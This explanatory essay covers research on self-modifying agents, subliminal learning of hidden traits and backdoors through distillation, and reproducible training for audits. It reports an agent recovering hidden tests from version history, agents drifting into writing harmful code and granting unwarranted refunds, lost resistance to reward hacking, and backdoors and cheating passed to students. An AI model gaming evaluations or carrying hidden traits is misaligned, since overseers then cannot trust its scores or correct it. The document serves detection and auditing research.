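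Tests also have to stay out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can read the answers may get a perfect score whether or not it has improved. During early trials, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recovered the hidden tests and model solutions from the version history left in its working files. Roesner and Kohno found the same leak in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, and closed it before the main experiments. Hyperagents' designers confirmed the problem.

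### Drift without an attacker

A self-modifying agent can also become less safe when nobody is attacking it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this *misevolution* and looks for it in agents that change their weights, memories, tools or workflows.

In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and recorded the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its prompt and no change to its weights, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. It produced successful harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%, so more than half of the answers that weren't refusals still failed to do harm.

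Another system adjusted its workflow over 20 rounds to score better on ordinary programming tasks, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow makes three separate attempts at each task and then selects an answer, which looks harmless. But suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of ending in refusal, and the selection step returns a refusal only when all three attempts refuse. If the attempts were independent, the system would refuse 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. This is only a rough explanation, because attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but it shows how a reasonable improvement can weaken a safeguard that no individual edit was meant to change.

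Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that remembered its past ratings. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it came to associate refunds with good ratings. The agents with the poisoned benchmark also generalised too far from something that had once earned a reward.

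Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports evidence of declining safety along all four routes, mostly from work on text and code. According to the survey, whether a loop with no human input can keep a system safe over many cycles is still an open question.

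Safety doesn't decline on every measure, however. In *Towards Healthy Evolution*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) applied two self-training methods to six open models. Without supervision, the average success rate of harmful requests rose in three models and fell in the other three. Resistance to taking shortcuts for reward fell in five of the six.

### Supervision from outside the loop

Shi and colleagues then added a supervisor that commented on the tasks, reasoning and results at each step. It could point out problems but didn't supply solutions, and a summary of its comments went into the agents' prompts for later steps. The success rate of harmful requests was 0.6 to 6.0 percentage points lower with the supervisor in all six models. Resistance to reward shortcuts improved in five models and stayed the same in one. In the largest model trained with one of the methods, resistance had fallen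 from 61.0% to 34.1% without the supervisor, but reached 73.2% with it.

The gains were already close to their maximum when the supervisor reviewed a random 30% to 40% of the material. Comments on the test results mattered most, and removing them lowered performance by an average of 14.3% across the five measures.

These results are encouraging for human oversight, which couldn't cover every step of a fast-changing system. But a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, stood in for the human supervisor. Self-training didn't change its weights, so it couldn't drift along with the models it supervised, but it came from the same family and may have shared some of their blind spots from the start. The supervised agents also had a prompt that told them not to produce harmful code or manipulate their rewards, while the unsupervised agents apparently kept their original prompts. Some of the improvement may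 therefore have come from these fixed rules.

Designers can protect the checks more directly. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own core. Its designers treat prompts, tests, review rules and the choice of model as places where an edit could weaken security. Fixed guards stop the agent's ordinary editing tools from changing the files that govern it, and a version history lets the operator inspect and reverse its changes. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest giving a self-improving system a part it cannot modify, which would evaluate the rest of the system and could halt it.

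A protected evaluator can still approve corruption if an attacker controls the evidence it uses. The agents could not edit the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection process, and in the runs with Qwen3.5-397B that process worked as intended. It kept the contaminated agents because they scored full marks on the attacker's benchmark.

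## Can a hidden trait reach a successor through clean-looking training data?

A developer who suspects that a model is corrupted might go back to an earlier, clean version and train it on the suspect model's best outputs, after filtering out anything objectionable. This is a bit like rebuilding a compiler from clean source, and it can fail for a related reason.

In *distillation*, one model, the *student*, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the *teacher*. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

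### Owls in the numbers

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw away every answer that broke a strict format, which left only sequences such as "285, 574, 384". Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these sequences and asked it about its favourite animal in many different ways.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Control students, whose teacher had no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time. Both groups were trained to continue lists of numbers, so that task alone doesn't explain the difference.

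Harmful traits passed on in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its sequences, but the student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In a more realistic version, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

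A teacher may be able to pass on a hidden trait without writing any of the student's training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, each scored once by a judge model. The student could still pick up a hidden trait of the judge.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student model start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs for one small enough step, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher.

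A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + *d* the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait, where *d* is a small change. For the training inputs, let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes a step *s* that reduces the squared difference, then

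*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying by the teacher's own change gives

*d* · *s* = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. The product is zero only if that change doesn't affect the teacher's outputs on these inputs. The argument holds whatever the inputs are about, so it applies even to lists of numbers.

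If the student starts from different weights, it has a different matrix, and its outputs already differed from the teacher's before the teacher acquired the trait. The product can then be positive or negative, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned from labelled digits. The student had the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It could then recognise digits, although its training included no images of them. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that both sets of outputs draw on the same internal features, so matching one set also changes the other.

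The theorem covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may stop following the teacher once it has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that the alignment lasted over many steps, at least in the digit network. The theorem also doesn't predict how strongly any particular trait will come through, so that has to be measured.

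### What someone reading the data would miss

Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the hidden traits in the data and also read many examples themselves, but neither method worked reliably. A list of numbers contains no reference to owls, and whatever connects the numbers to owls is in the weights of the model that wrote them.

Some of the signal that carries a hidden trait is in a small number of *tokens*, the words, parts of words or numbers that language models process. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) looked for the rare positions where teacher models with different preferences would choose different tokens. Leaving these positions out of training mostly stopped the preference from being passed on, but finding them requires knowing which preferences to compare.

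The signal may also be spread across the whole dataset. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number appeared at the start of a biased teacher's answers, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. No single list would look odd to a reader, because the bias is in how often each number appears across the dataset.

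Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's stated favourite animal without using a teacher. They calculated which uniformly random numbers would push the model towards naming a chosen animal, such as an elephant, and left selected numbers out of training. The numbers that worked best varied between models, even those made by the same recipe with different random starting points, so a list that pushes one model towards elephants can have no such effect on another.

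### A preference as a direction

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how training on numbers can give a student a preference. A *steering vector* is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, much as Lindsey injected a pattern for bread. Blank and colleagues found that telling a model it loves cats has nearly the same effect as adding a steering vector. This vector makes the model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, in a way that depends on that model's weights. A student can learn to pick the same numbers by learning to add a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

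They tested this by intervening on the teacher. When they kept the instruction to love an animal but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, the numbers it generated no longer passed on the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added the vector, the numbers passed on the preference again. In the student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait.

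The account predicts weak transfer between different models. A student built on a different model from the teacher will also have a direction for cats, but that direction will affect its choice of numbers differently, so learning it won't help the student imitate the teacher. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own vectors to OLMo, it became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

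The single-vector account doesn't explain every case. Blank and colleagues reported that Qwen students did not learn preferences for rabbits or frogs, whose vectors had no effect on the model's stated favourites. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later got both preferences to transfer strongly to the same Qwen model by adjusting the training settings. More complex traits are also hard to explain with a single vector.

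### How much does a different base model protect?

In the first study, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other despite being different models, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. The 2025 summary therefore concluded that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. The version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (April 2026), widens this to "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". That wording could include models that have different starting weights but behave alike, although the theorem doesn't guarantee the effect for them.

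Tang and colleagues examined separately the things that two models can have in common. They trained thousands of students with various settings and counted how many were more likely than every control student to name the animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
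| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these shares are well above chance, so the trait can transfer without a shared starting point. The effect is usually small without one, but the exceptions are worrying, because one student with different starting weights and data order rose by 61.1 points.

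Feng and colleagues made the most direct comparison using larger models. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen teacher that had been instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once on the full dataset, but two runs per student on a fifth of the data showed the same gap. Using a different base model for the student removed most of the effect, but the remaining few percent could matter if the trait were dangerous.

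Ordinary text offers much less protection. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion gave short answers to everyday requests. The researchers removed every answer that two kinds of filter linked to the subject, but students from other model families still acquired the liking when trained on the remaining answers. When the subject was Ronald Reagan, a Gemma student named him as a favourite in 6% of answers, a Llama student in 74% and a Qwen student in 96%, compared with zero for each control. Having another model paraphrase every answer didn't reliably prevent the transfer.

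The effect probably occurs because some meaning survives the filters. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 answers in the data meant to favour Catholicism. A newer model with the same filtering instructions rejected about half of the answers containing such words, but only 2% of the rest. With the smallest adapter, students trained on this more strictly filtered data named Catholicism about half as often. These words have much the same meaning across model families, which would explain why the effect crosses between them. If so, phantom transfer also leaves evidence that a good enough reader might find, while number sequences may not.

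### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A fondness for owls is harmless and easy to produce with a one-line instruction. In *Beyond Owls* (October 2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested traits closer to the corruptions people worry about.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Model without the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| Answering in French when a prompt contains a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
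| Trying to cheat at chess | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% |

The student that learned to count letters had trained on answers to unrelated requests, and the other two had trained on number sequences. The French rule is a backdoor triggered by female names, and the student learned the trigger as well as the behaviour. It answered in French for 20.2% of prompts with female names that its teacher had not trained on, and never when a prompt contained a male name or no name.

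These results depend heavily on the set-up. For the backdoor, Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher. They also trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain far more information than the tokens it chose. With only the chosen tokens, the student needed 50 times as much data, and it answered in French for at most 17.0% of the prompts and for 8.5% by the end of training. In another experiment, a student partly learned an arbitrary mathematical function from its teacher's probabilities, but learned only the format of the answers from the chosen tokens.

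Dubiński and colleagues also tried to reproduce the skills with a steering vector. Their best vector raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8%, but it failed completely on counts higher than those it had trained on, where the student got 11.1% right. Subliminal learning therefore seems able to transfer more than a single vector can hold.

Whether a trait passes to a student also depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from LoRA, a common kind of small adapter, and would not occur if developers updated all the weights. Feng and colleagues found that this was true only for small datasets. With 25,800 sequences, a student with all its weights updated named cats 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student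 strongly preferred cats. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with little capacity can't memorise individual sequences, so it has to learn something simple that explains them all, such as the teacher's preference. More data has a similar effect because it makes memorising harder.

A developer therefore can't clear a dataset by training one student on it and finding nothing wrong. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. They trained a model only on poisoned examples, all of which contained a particular instruction, and it gave misaligned answers about as often as one that hadn't been trained on them (7%). When they added clean examples without the instruction, so that only a fifth of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% when the instruction was present. The contrast between the two sets, each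 of which could pass a test on its own, had taught the model to connect the bad behaviour with the instruction.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

In June 2026, *AI Integrity* (2026) reported that its authors knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning or phantom transfer attacks. Several partial techniques have appeared since.

For ordinary text, Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, examine a dataset as a whole. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract the list for a clean model's answer, average the results, and look for the words closest to this average. With a clean copy of the teacher for comparison, the 20 closest words included one related to the hidden subject for 97% of datasets, and one related to a given wrong subject for 7%. Without the clean copy, the figures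 were 57% and 11%. All the answers in these datasets came from a biased teacher, so a dataset with only a few such answers would be harder to identify. The method also relies on meaning, which number sequences don't have.

Other methods examine the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's weights from the student's and calculates which words the difference makes more likely. This *weight lens* identified the trait of nearly every student tested, without access to the training data.

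Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare several students. They have one teacher write datasets for different tasks, train a copy of the base model on each, and record the change in weights, Δⱼ, for each dataset *j*. A trait should affect every change by about the same amount, while useful skills should vary from task to task. If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* is the matrix of variances and covariances between datasets, they estimate the trait's direction as

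*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹Δ̄.

When the directions vary independently, this amounts to dividing each one's average by its variance. If a skill has an average of 5 and a variance of 4, and a trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01, the skill scores 1.25 and the trait scores 100.

Egan and colleagues used nine datasets to estimate the direction, then removed it from a student trained on a tenth dataset. The student lost the animal preference and did its task as well as before. When they instead pushed the weights much further in that direction, the model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could reveal a trait nobody had thought to test for. But the calculation always returns some direction, even when there is no trait. They tested the method only on animal preferences in one model, and a backdoor might not affect every dataset evenly enough for the method to detect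 it.

Both weight methods use the original base model as an independent reference, so they would miss a trait that it already had.

### How far the compiler comparison holds

Unlike Thompson's source code, which was clean, the training data in subliminal learning carries the corruption in a form that looks clean but affects certain models. It can corrupt a previously intact model, so going back to a clean base model doesn't help if the suspect model wrote the new training data.

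Using a base model with a different ancestry also protects less than using a different compiler does in diverse double-compiling. Such a model usually acquires much less of a trait from number sequences, but it may still acquire some, and it may acquire a great deal from ordinary text.

The biggest difference is how faithfully the corruption is copied. Thompson's backdoor copied itself exactly, but the French backdoor's rate of French answers fell from 95.5% to 23.5% in one generation. At that rate of decline, the next student would answer in French about 6% of the time and the one after that about 1.4%. Simple preferences might last longer, since some of Feng and colleagues' students named the teacher's animal in nearly every answer. Tang and colleagues found that some versions of a model pass on preferences well but acquire them poorly, and others the reverse, so one generation's result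 is a poor predictor of the next.

The trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats, and the students named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The students had learned to bring up cats but mostly not to dislike them. But students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson rarely chose it as their favourite.

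These experiments each follow a trait from one teacher to one generation of students, so they don't show whether it would fade, level off or grow over many generations. A trait that passes poorly from teacher to student could still persist if the tests used to choose each new model happened to favour it, as the poisoned benchmark favoured Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents.

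## Can a training run be repeated exactly enough to check it?

If a model's makers publish their data and code, anyone with enough computers can train the model again and compare the new weights with the old ones. This is a regeneration check, with training in place of compilation. For most models, the same data and code give slightly different weights on different machines, so the comparison has to allow small differences, and a dishonest trainer can hide changes among them. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

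### Why the same code gives different weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every addition. In one common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 65,504 are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add three numbers in this format in two different orders:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

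The bracket in the second line should equal −65,503, but the format can't hold that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and loses the 1.

A GPU, the type of processor that does most AI training, splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and then combines the subtotals. GPUs differ in how they do this, so the same sum can give different results. In another example from Badash and colleagues, the exact answer is 0.002, but one Nvidia GPU gives 0.0020 and another gives 0. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that repeating a training run on the same type of GPU gave identical models, but that each of three types gave a different model, even with the same software and random numbers.

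A server usually processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch also affects how the software splits its sums, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this as the main reason that a model gives varying answers even when it always picks the most probable next token. The researchers asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

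In training, the number of GPUs also affects the result. Each GPU calculates how the weights should change to fit its share of the data, and the cluster adds up these proposed changes, called *gradients*. Changing the number of GPUs changes how the numbers are grouped when they are added, which changes the rounding. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences can grow over a long run.

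Little of this variation is truly random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on the same type of GPU, with the same software, batch size and parallel layout, and got identical results in nearly every case. The exceptions came from software that let different parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

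### What exactness costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the small programs that do a GPU's arithmetic so that the batch size no longer affects the order of addition. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some optimisation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that developers of another system, SGLang, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

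Developers also have a reason apart from auditing to want exactly repeatable arithmetic, since it can make reinforcement learning more stable. One program generates the model's answers and another recalculates their probabilities to update the weights, and the two usually round differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's reward collapse partway through training unless the researchers corrected for it. When both programs produced the same bits, training went smoothly without a correction. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source version of this matched setup for a model with 1.7 billion weights.

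*Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, explains how to make two complete reinforcement learning runs match. Users have to fix the GPU arithmetic, the random numbers, the composition of batches, the order of requests and the way a separate reward model scores answers. This typically reduces speed by 10% to 30%, and by much more when there is a reward model, which must then score answers one at a time. The method doesn't work for agents that use tools over several turns, because tools take varying amounts of time to respond and requests therefore reach the server in a different order on each run. This is a serious gap, since most self-modifying agents work this way. An auditor could still repeat the weight updates from a recording of what the agent did, but would have to trust the recording.

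ByteDance uses exact comparison to debug its own training runs. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records a short fingerprint of the numbers at each main operation in a model, lines up the fingerprints from two runs and reports the first mismatch. In one run on about a thousand GPUs, an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps, and experts spent five days on experiments without finding the cause, a timing fault that had corrupted a few rows of numbers on one GPU. The training error was identical to that of a correct run at step 3,080 and differed by only 0.00001 at step 3,081, which is within most tolerances.

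The system has helped diagnose 20 bugs in production, reducing diagnosis time from days to minutes. It has also caught more than 21 cases in which hardware produced wrong numbers without reporting an error. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who also work on ByteDance's training systems, report that standard tests miss over 60% of the devices with such faults.

Zhou and colleagues consider it too expensive to make a whole production system deterministic, so they remove the variation they can easily control and treat the rest as a possible bug. The method also needs a second run for comparison, which is expensive for a large model. It suits a company looking for its own mistakes, but an outside auditor would also need the data, the code, and a way to reproduce the same bits on other hardware.

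### Open-1B

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that anyone can audit step by step. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The training took 80,957 steps and about a month. They published the full dataset, the training code, a hash for every step and a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the training state) for every hundredth step. They released a program that repeats any step on ordinary Nvidia GPUs, PC processors or Apple computers and gets exactly the same bits.

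Gensyn's arithmetic library, RepOps, makes this possible by fixing choices that normally depend on the hardware:

- Every sum follows one order on all machines.
- Some processors multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice. RepOps always rounds twice.
- Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps does the same everywhere.
- Each random number depends only on a starting number, the *seed*, and its position in the sequence.

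The order of the training documents likewise depends only on the seed and the dataset, not on how many GPUs share the work.

To repeat a step, the auditor's machine does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another. It adds their gradients in the same groupings the cluster used, updates the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one. If the hashes match, the step followed from the declared data and code.

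A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds. It would take a single H100 about 22 minutes, and a laptop far longer. To audit a step between two checkpoints, an auditor has to start from the earlier checkpoint and repeat the steps leading up to the one being audited. One H100 would need more than three and a half years to repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to certify different steps. Together, the auditors have to repeat nearly every step. If the trainer had tampered with only one, auditors who repeated 1,000 steps chosen at random would have about a 1.2% chance of including it.

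Exactness made training much slower. Standard software trained the same design 6.8 times as fast on eight GPUs and 5.2 times as fast on 48. The gap on eight GPUs would have been about twelvefold if the researchers hadn't done much of the arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers. Hashing the full training state added six seconds to each step. Partly because of this overhead, Open-1B was trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. It averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo scores 31.9. A company training a frontier model is unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown.

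Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary. An auditor who uses it to repeat a step relies on the same arithmetic software as the trainer, so a fault in the library could cause the same error in both results, and the hashes would still match. Since RepOps defines a single correct result for each operation, another team that knew all its rules could in principle write its own version and compare the results, much as diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler.

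### Finding the first disputed step

If an auditor repeats a whole run and gets different weights, the trainer may have cheated, or the auditor may have made a mistake or be lying. A court or customer deciding between them can't afford to repeat the run.

Srivastava and colleagues adapted a solution that others had developed for blockchains. Both parties build a *Merkle tree* by hashing their checkpoints, hashing those hashes in pairs, and then pairing and hashing the results until a single hash remains. After handing over this final hash, the trainer can't change their account of any checkpoint without the auditor noticing.

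If the final hashes differ, the two parties search for the step where their runs diverged. Suppose the run has 100,000 steps, with a hash for each, and the parties agree on the starting weights. They first compare their hashes for step 50,000. If those match, the runs diverged later, so they compare step 75,000. If the hashes for step 75,000 differ, the runs diverged between those two steps, so they compare step 62,500. Each comparison halves the range, and 2¹⁷ (131,072) is more than 100,000, so they need at most 17 comparisons to find the step.

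At that point, both parties agree on the weights before the step but disagree about the weights after it. At least one of them must have done the step wrong, and a judge can find out who by repeating that step alone. If checkpoints are saved only every 100 steps, ten comparisons are enough, but the judge has to repeat 100 steps.

Checking a training run by repeating it works only if honest parties get identical results. Srivastava and colleagues achieved that across three types of GPU by calculating with extra digits and then rounding. When a number fell close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer recorded which way it was rounded, and the auditor rounded it the same way. For an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million, the auditor had to correct its rounding only about 20 to 25 times per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as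 long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

A dishonest trainer could use the recorded rounding decisions to choose among slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues think this choice is too limited to plant a particular backdoor, though they say the question needs more work. RepOps avoids the problem because it leaves no rounding decisions to record.

The scheme is called optimistic because the trainer's result stands unless somebody challenges it. It therefore needs at least one honest auditor with the resources to repeat the entire run. With the 17 comparisons, settling a dispute takes little computation, but an auditor still has to repeat the run to discover a fault.

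### Simulated rounding and zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor without the trainer's hardware may be able to simulate it. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers to the matrix units in three generations of Nvidia GPUs to work out how the units order and round their sums. The resulting simulators, which run on ordinary processors, exactly reproduced all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The researchers left whole models for later work.

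Cankaya simulated every calculation between input and output for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and found no differing bits. For this, whoever runs the model only has to record the type of GPU, the exact weights, the parallel layout, the software versions and the batch size. Rounding errors even help the auditor, because they depend on the setup and can reveal that it differs from the one the operator declared.

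Cankaya's simulation covers only running a finished model. Training also computes gradients, and some of the software that does this still adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Deterministic replacements exist, and Cankaya notes that developers of frontier models already prefer them.

Repeating or simulating a run normally means giving the auditor the weights and data, which many companies would refuse to do. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a trainer show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. Current systems are a long way from covering a full training run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that the first system to prove fine-tuning needs about 250 seconds for a single step on a model with 13 billion weights. The system also proves a version of the calculation with simplified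 arithmetic, not the rounding that the GPU actually did.

In one proposed design, the trainer commits to the data, the initial weights and the training procedure in advance, then publishes hashes of intermediate results during the run. A separate device records the traffic between machines so that the trainer can't fake a run. The auditor challenges the trainer to prove randomly chosen parts of the work.

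Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% overhead to training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the production of the proofs. Most of the overhead comes from making the arithmetic deterministic, which adds much less when the results don't have to match bit for bit on other types of hardware. They expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 open problems, so nobody has yet achieved this low overhead. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights for each token, both of which are now common at the frontier. A single altered step could also escape random challenges, as it could with Open-1B.

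### What a matching run repeats

Repeating a training run exactly means running the same code on the same data with the same seed. If the code or data is corrupted, the corruption affects both sets of weights in the same way, so their hashes match.

The student model picked up its teacher's preference for owls by training on numbers the teacher generated. An auditor who repeated that training exactly would get a bit-for-bit identical model. The match would show that nobody had interfered with the training, but it would be no evidence that the student was free of its teacher's trait.

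| Corruption | Does exact repetition expose it? |
|---|---|
| The trainer adds undeclared examples at one step | Yes, if somebody repeats that step |
| A GPU silently produces wrong numbers | Yes, if somebody repeats that step on sound hardware |
| The trainer tampers with the initial weights | Yes, if a declared seed determines them |
| The declared data contains poisoned examples | No |
| The declared training code contains a backdoor | No |
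| A corrupted parent model wrote or filtered the data | No |
| The arithmetic library contains a fault, and the auditor uses the same library | No |

The third row is relevant to the undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid in a network's initial random numbers. In Open-1B, the seed 42 determines all of these numbers. The trainer can't secretly replace them with specially constructed ones, because an auditor using the same seed would get numbers that don't match the trainer's.

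If every step of a repeated training run matches the original, and the arithmetic library is sound, any corruption must come from the declared inputs, so investigators know where to look. Rebuilding Thompson's compiler would not narrow the search this way, because its clean source gave no sign of the backdoor. Corruption in training inputs can still be very hard to find, as it was in the owl teacher's numbers.

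About 80% of Open-1B's training data is web pages from two public collections, whose makers used trained classifiers to select good text. Donaghy and colleagues relied on these selections and added only a few simple filters. The audit repeats the training on the selected pages but not the selection, so even an exact replay couldn't reveal corrupted classifiers, though nothing suggests that these were corrupted.

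Auditors could extend the check to data that a parent model wrote. If inference can be repeated exactly, they could run the declared parent on the recorded prompts and confirm that it produces the same examples. That would reveal whether anyone had swapped or edited the data afterwards. But a corrupted parent would write the same corrupted examples again, and auditors would have to use a different parent to find out how much the result depends on the original.

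### What to record and review

Hatta proposes seven requirements for reproducible AI builds, modelled on reproducible builds of ordinary software. The makers would have to list every input in machine-readable form, including the exact training data, the code that prepared it, the training settings, the initial weights or their seed, and the software and hardware. Training would have to be deterministic, and the makers would have to either declare the necessary hardware or remove hardware differences. Independent organisations would repeat at least some of the training and publish the hashes.

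The fifth requirement is for self-modifying systems. Their makers would keep a signed log that allows additions but no deletions. It would contain every intermediate checkpoint, every change the system made to its training code, and every dataset it wrote or selected for its own use. Each generation's check could then start from the recorded output of the previous one. Without the log, an exact replay of the tenth generation would not check the nine before it.

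As with a stored hash, the system must not have write access to the log, because it could leave out a dataset or describe a change misleadingly. Separate software therefore has to capture the files as the system uses them.

The log should also include the examples that a filter rejected. Long and Paulo's experiment suggests that a corrupted parent could influence its successor through what it removes, and a reviewer who sees only the remaining data can't compare it with the original set.

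Even with a complete log, somebody has to read the code changes, examine the data and decide whether the parent was fit to produce it. Exact repetition makes this review worthwhile because it establishes that the files under review are the ones that produced the model. It matters little whether the review or the replay comes first, but the review is the harder half of the check, and the replay doesn't replace it.

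Hatta would allow a declared numerical tolerance where full determinism is impractical. That makes the scheme easier to adopt but weakens it, because a tolerance could hide a fault like ByteDance's, which first appeared as a difference of 0.00001. He also accepts that repeating the full training run of a trillion-weight model is too expensive to reasonably require at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and letting auditors repeat only parts of larger runs.

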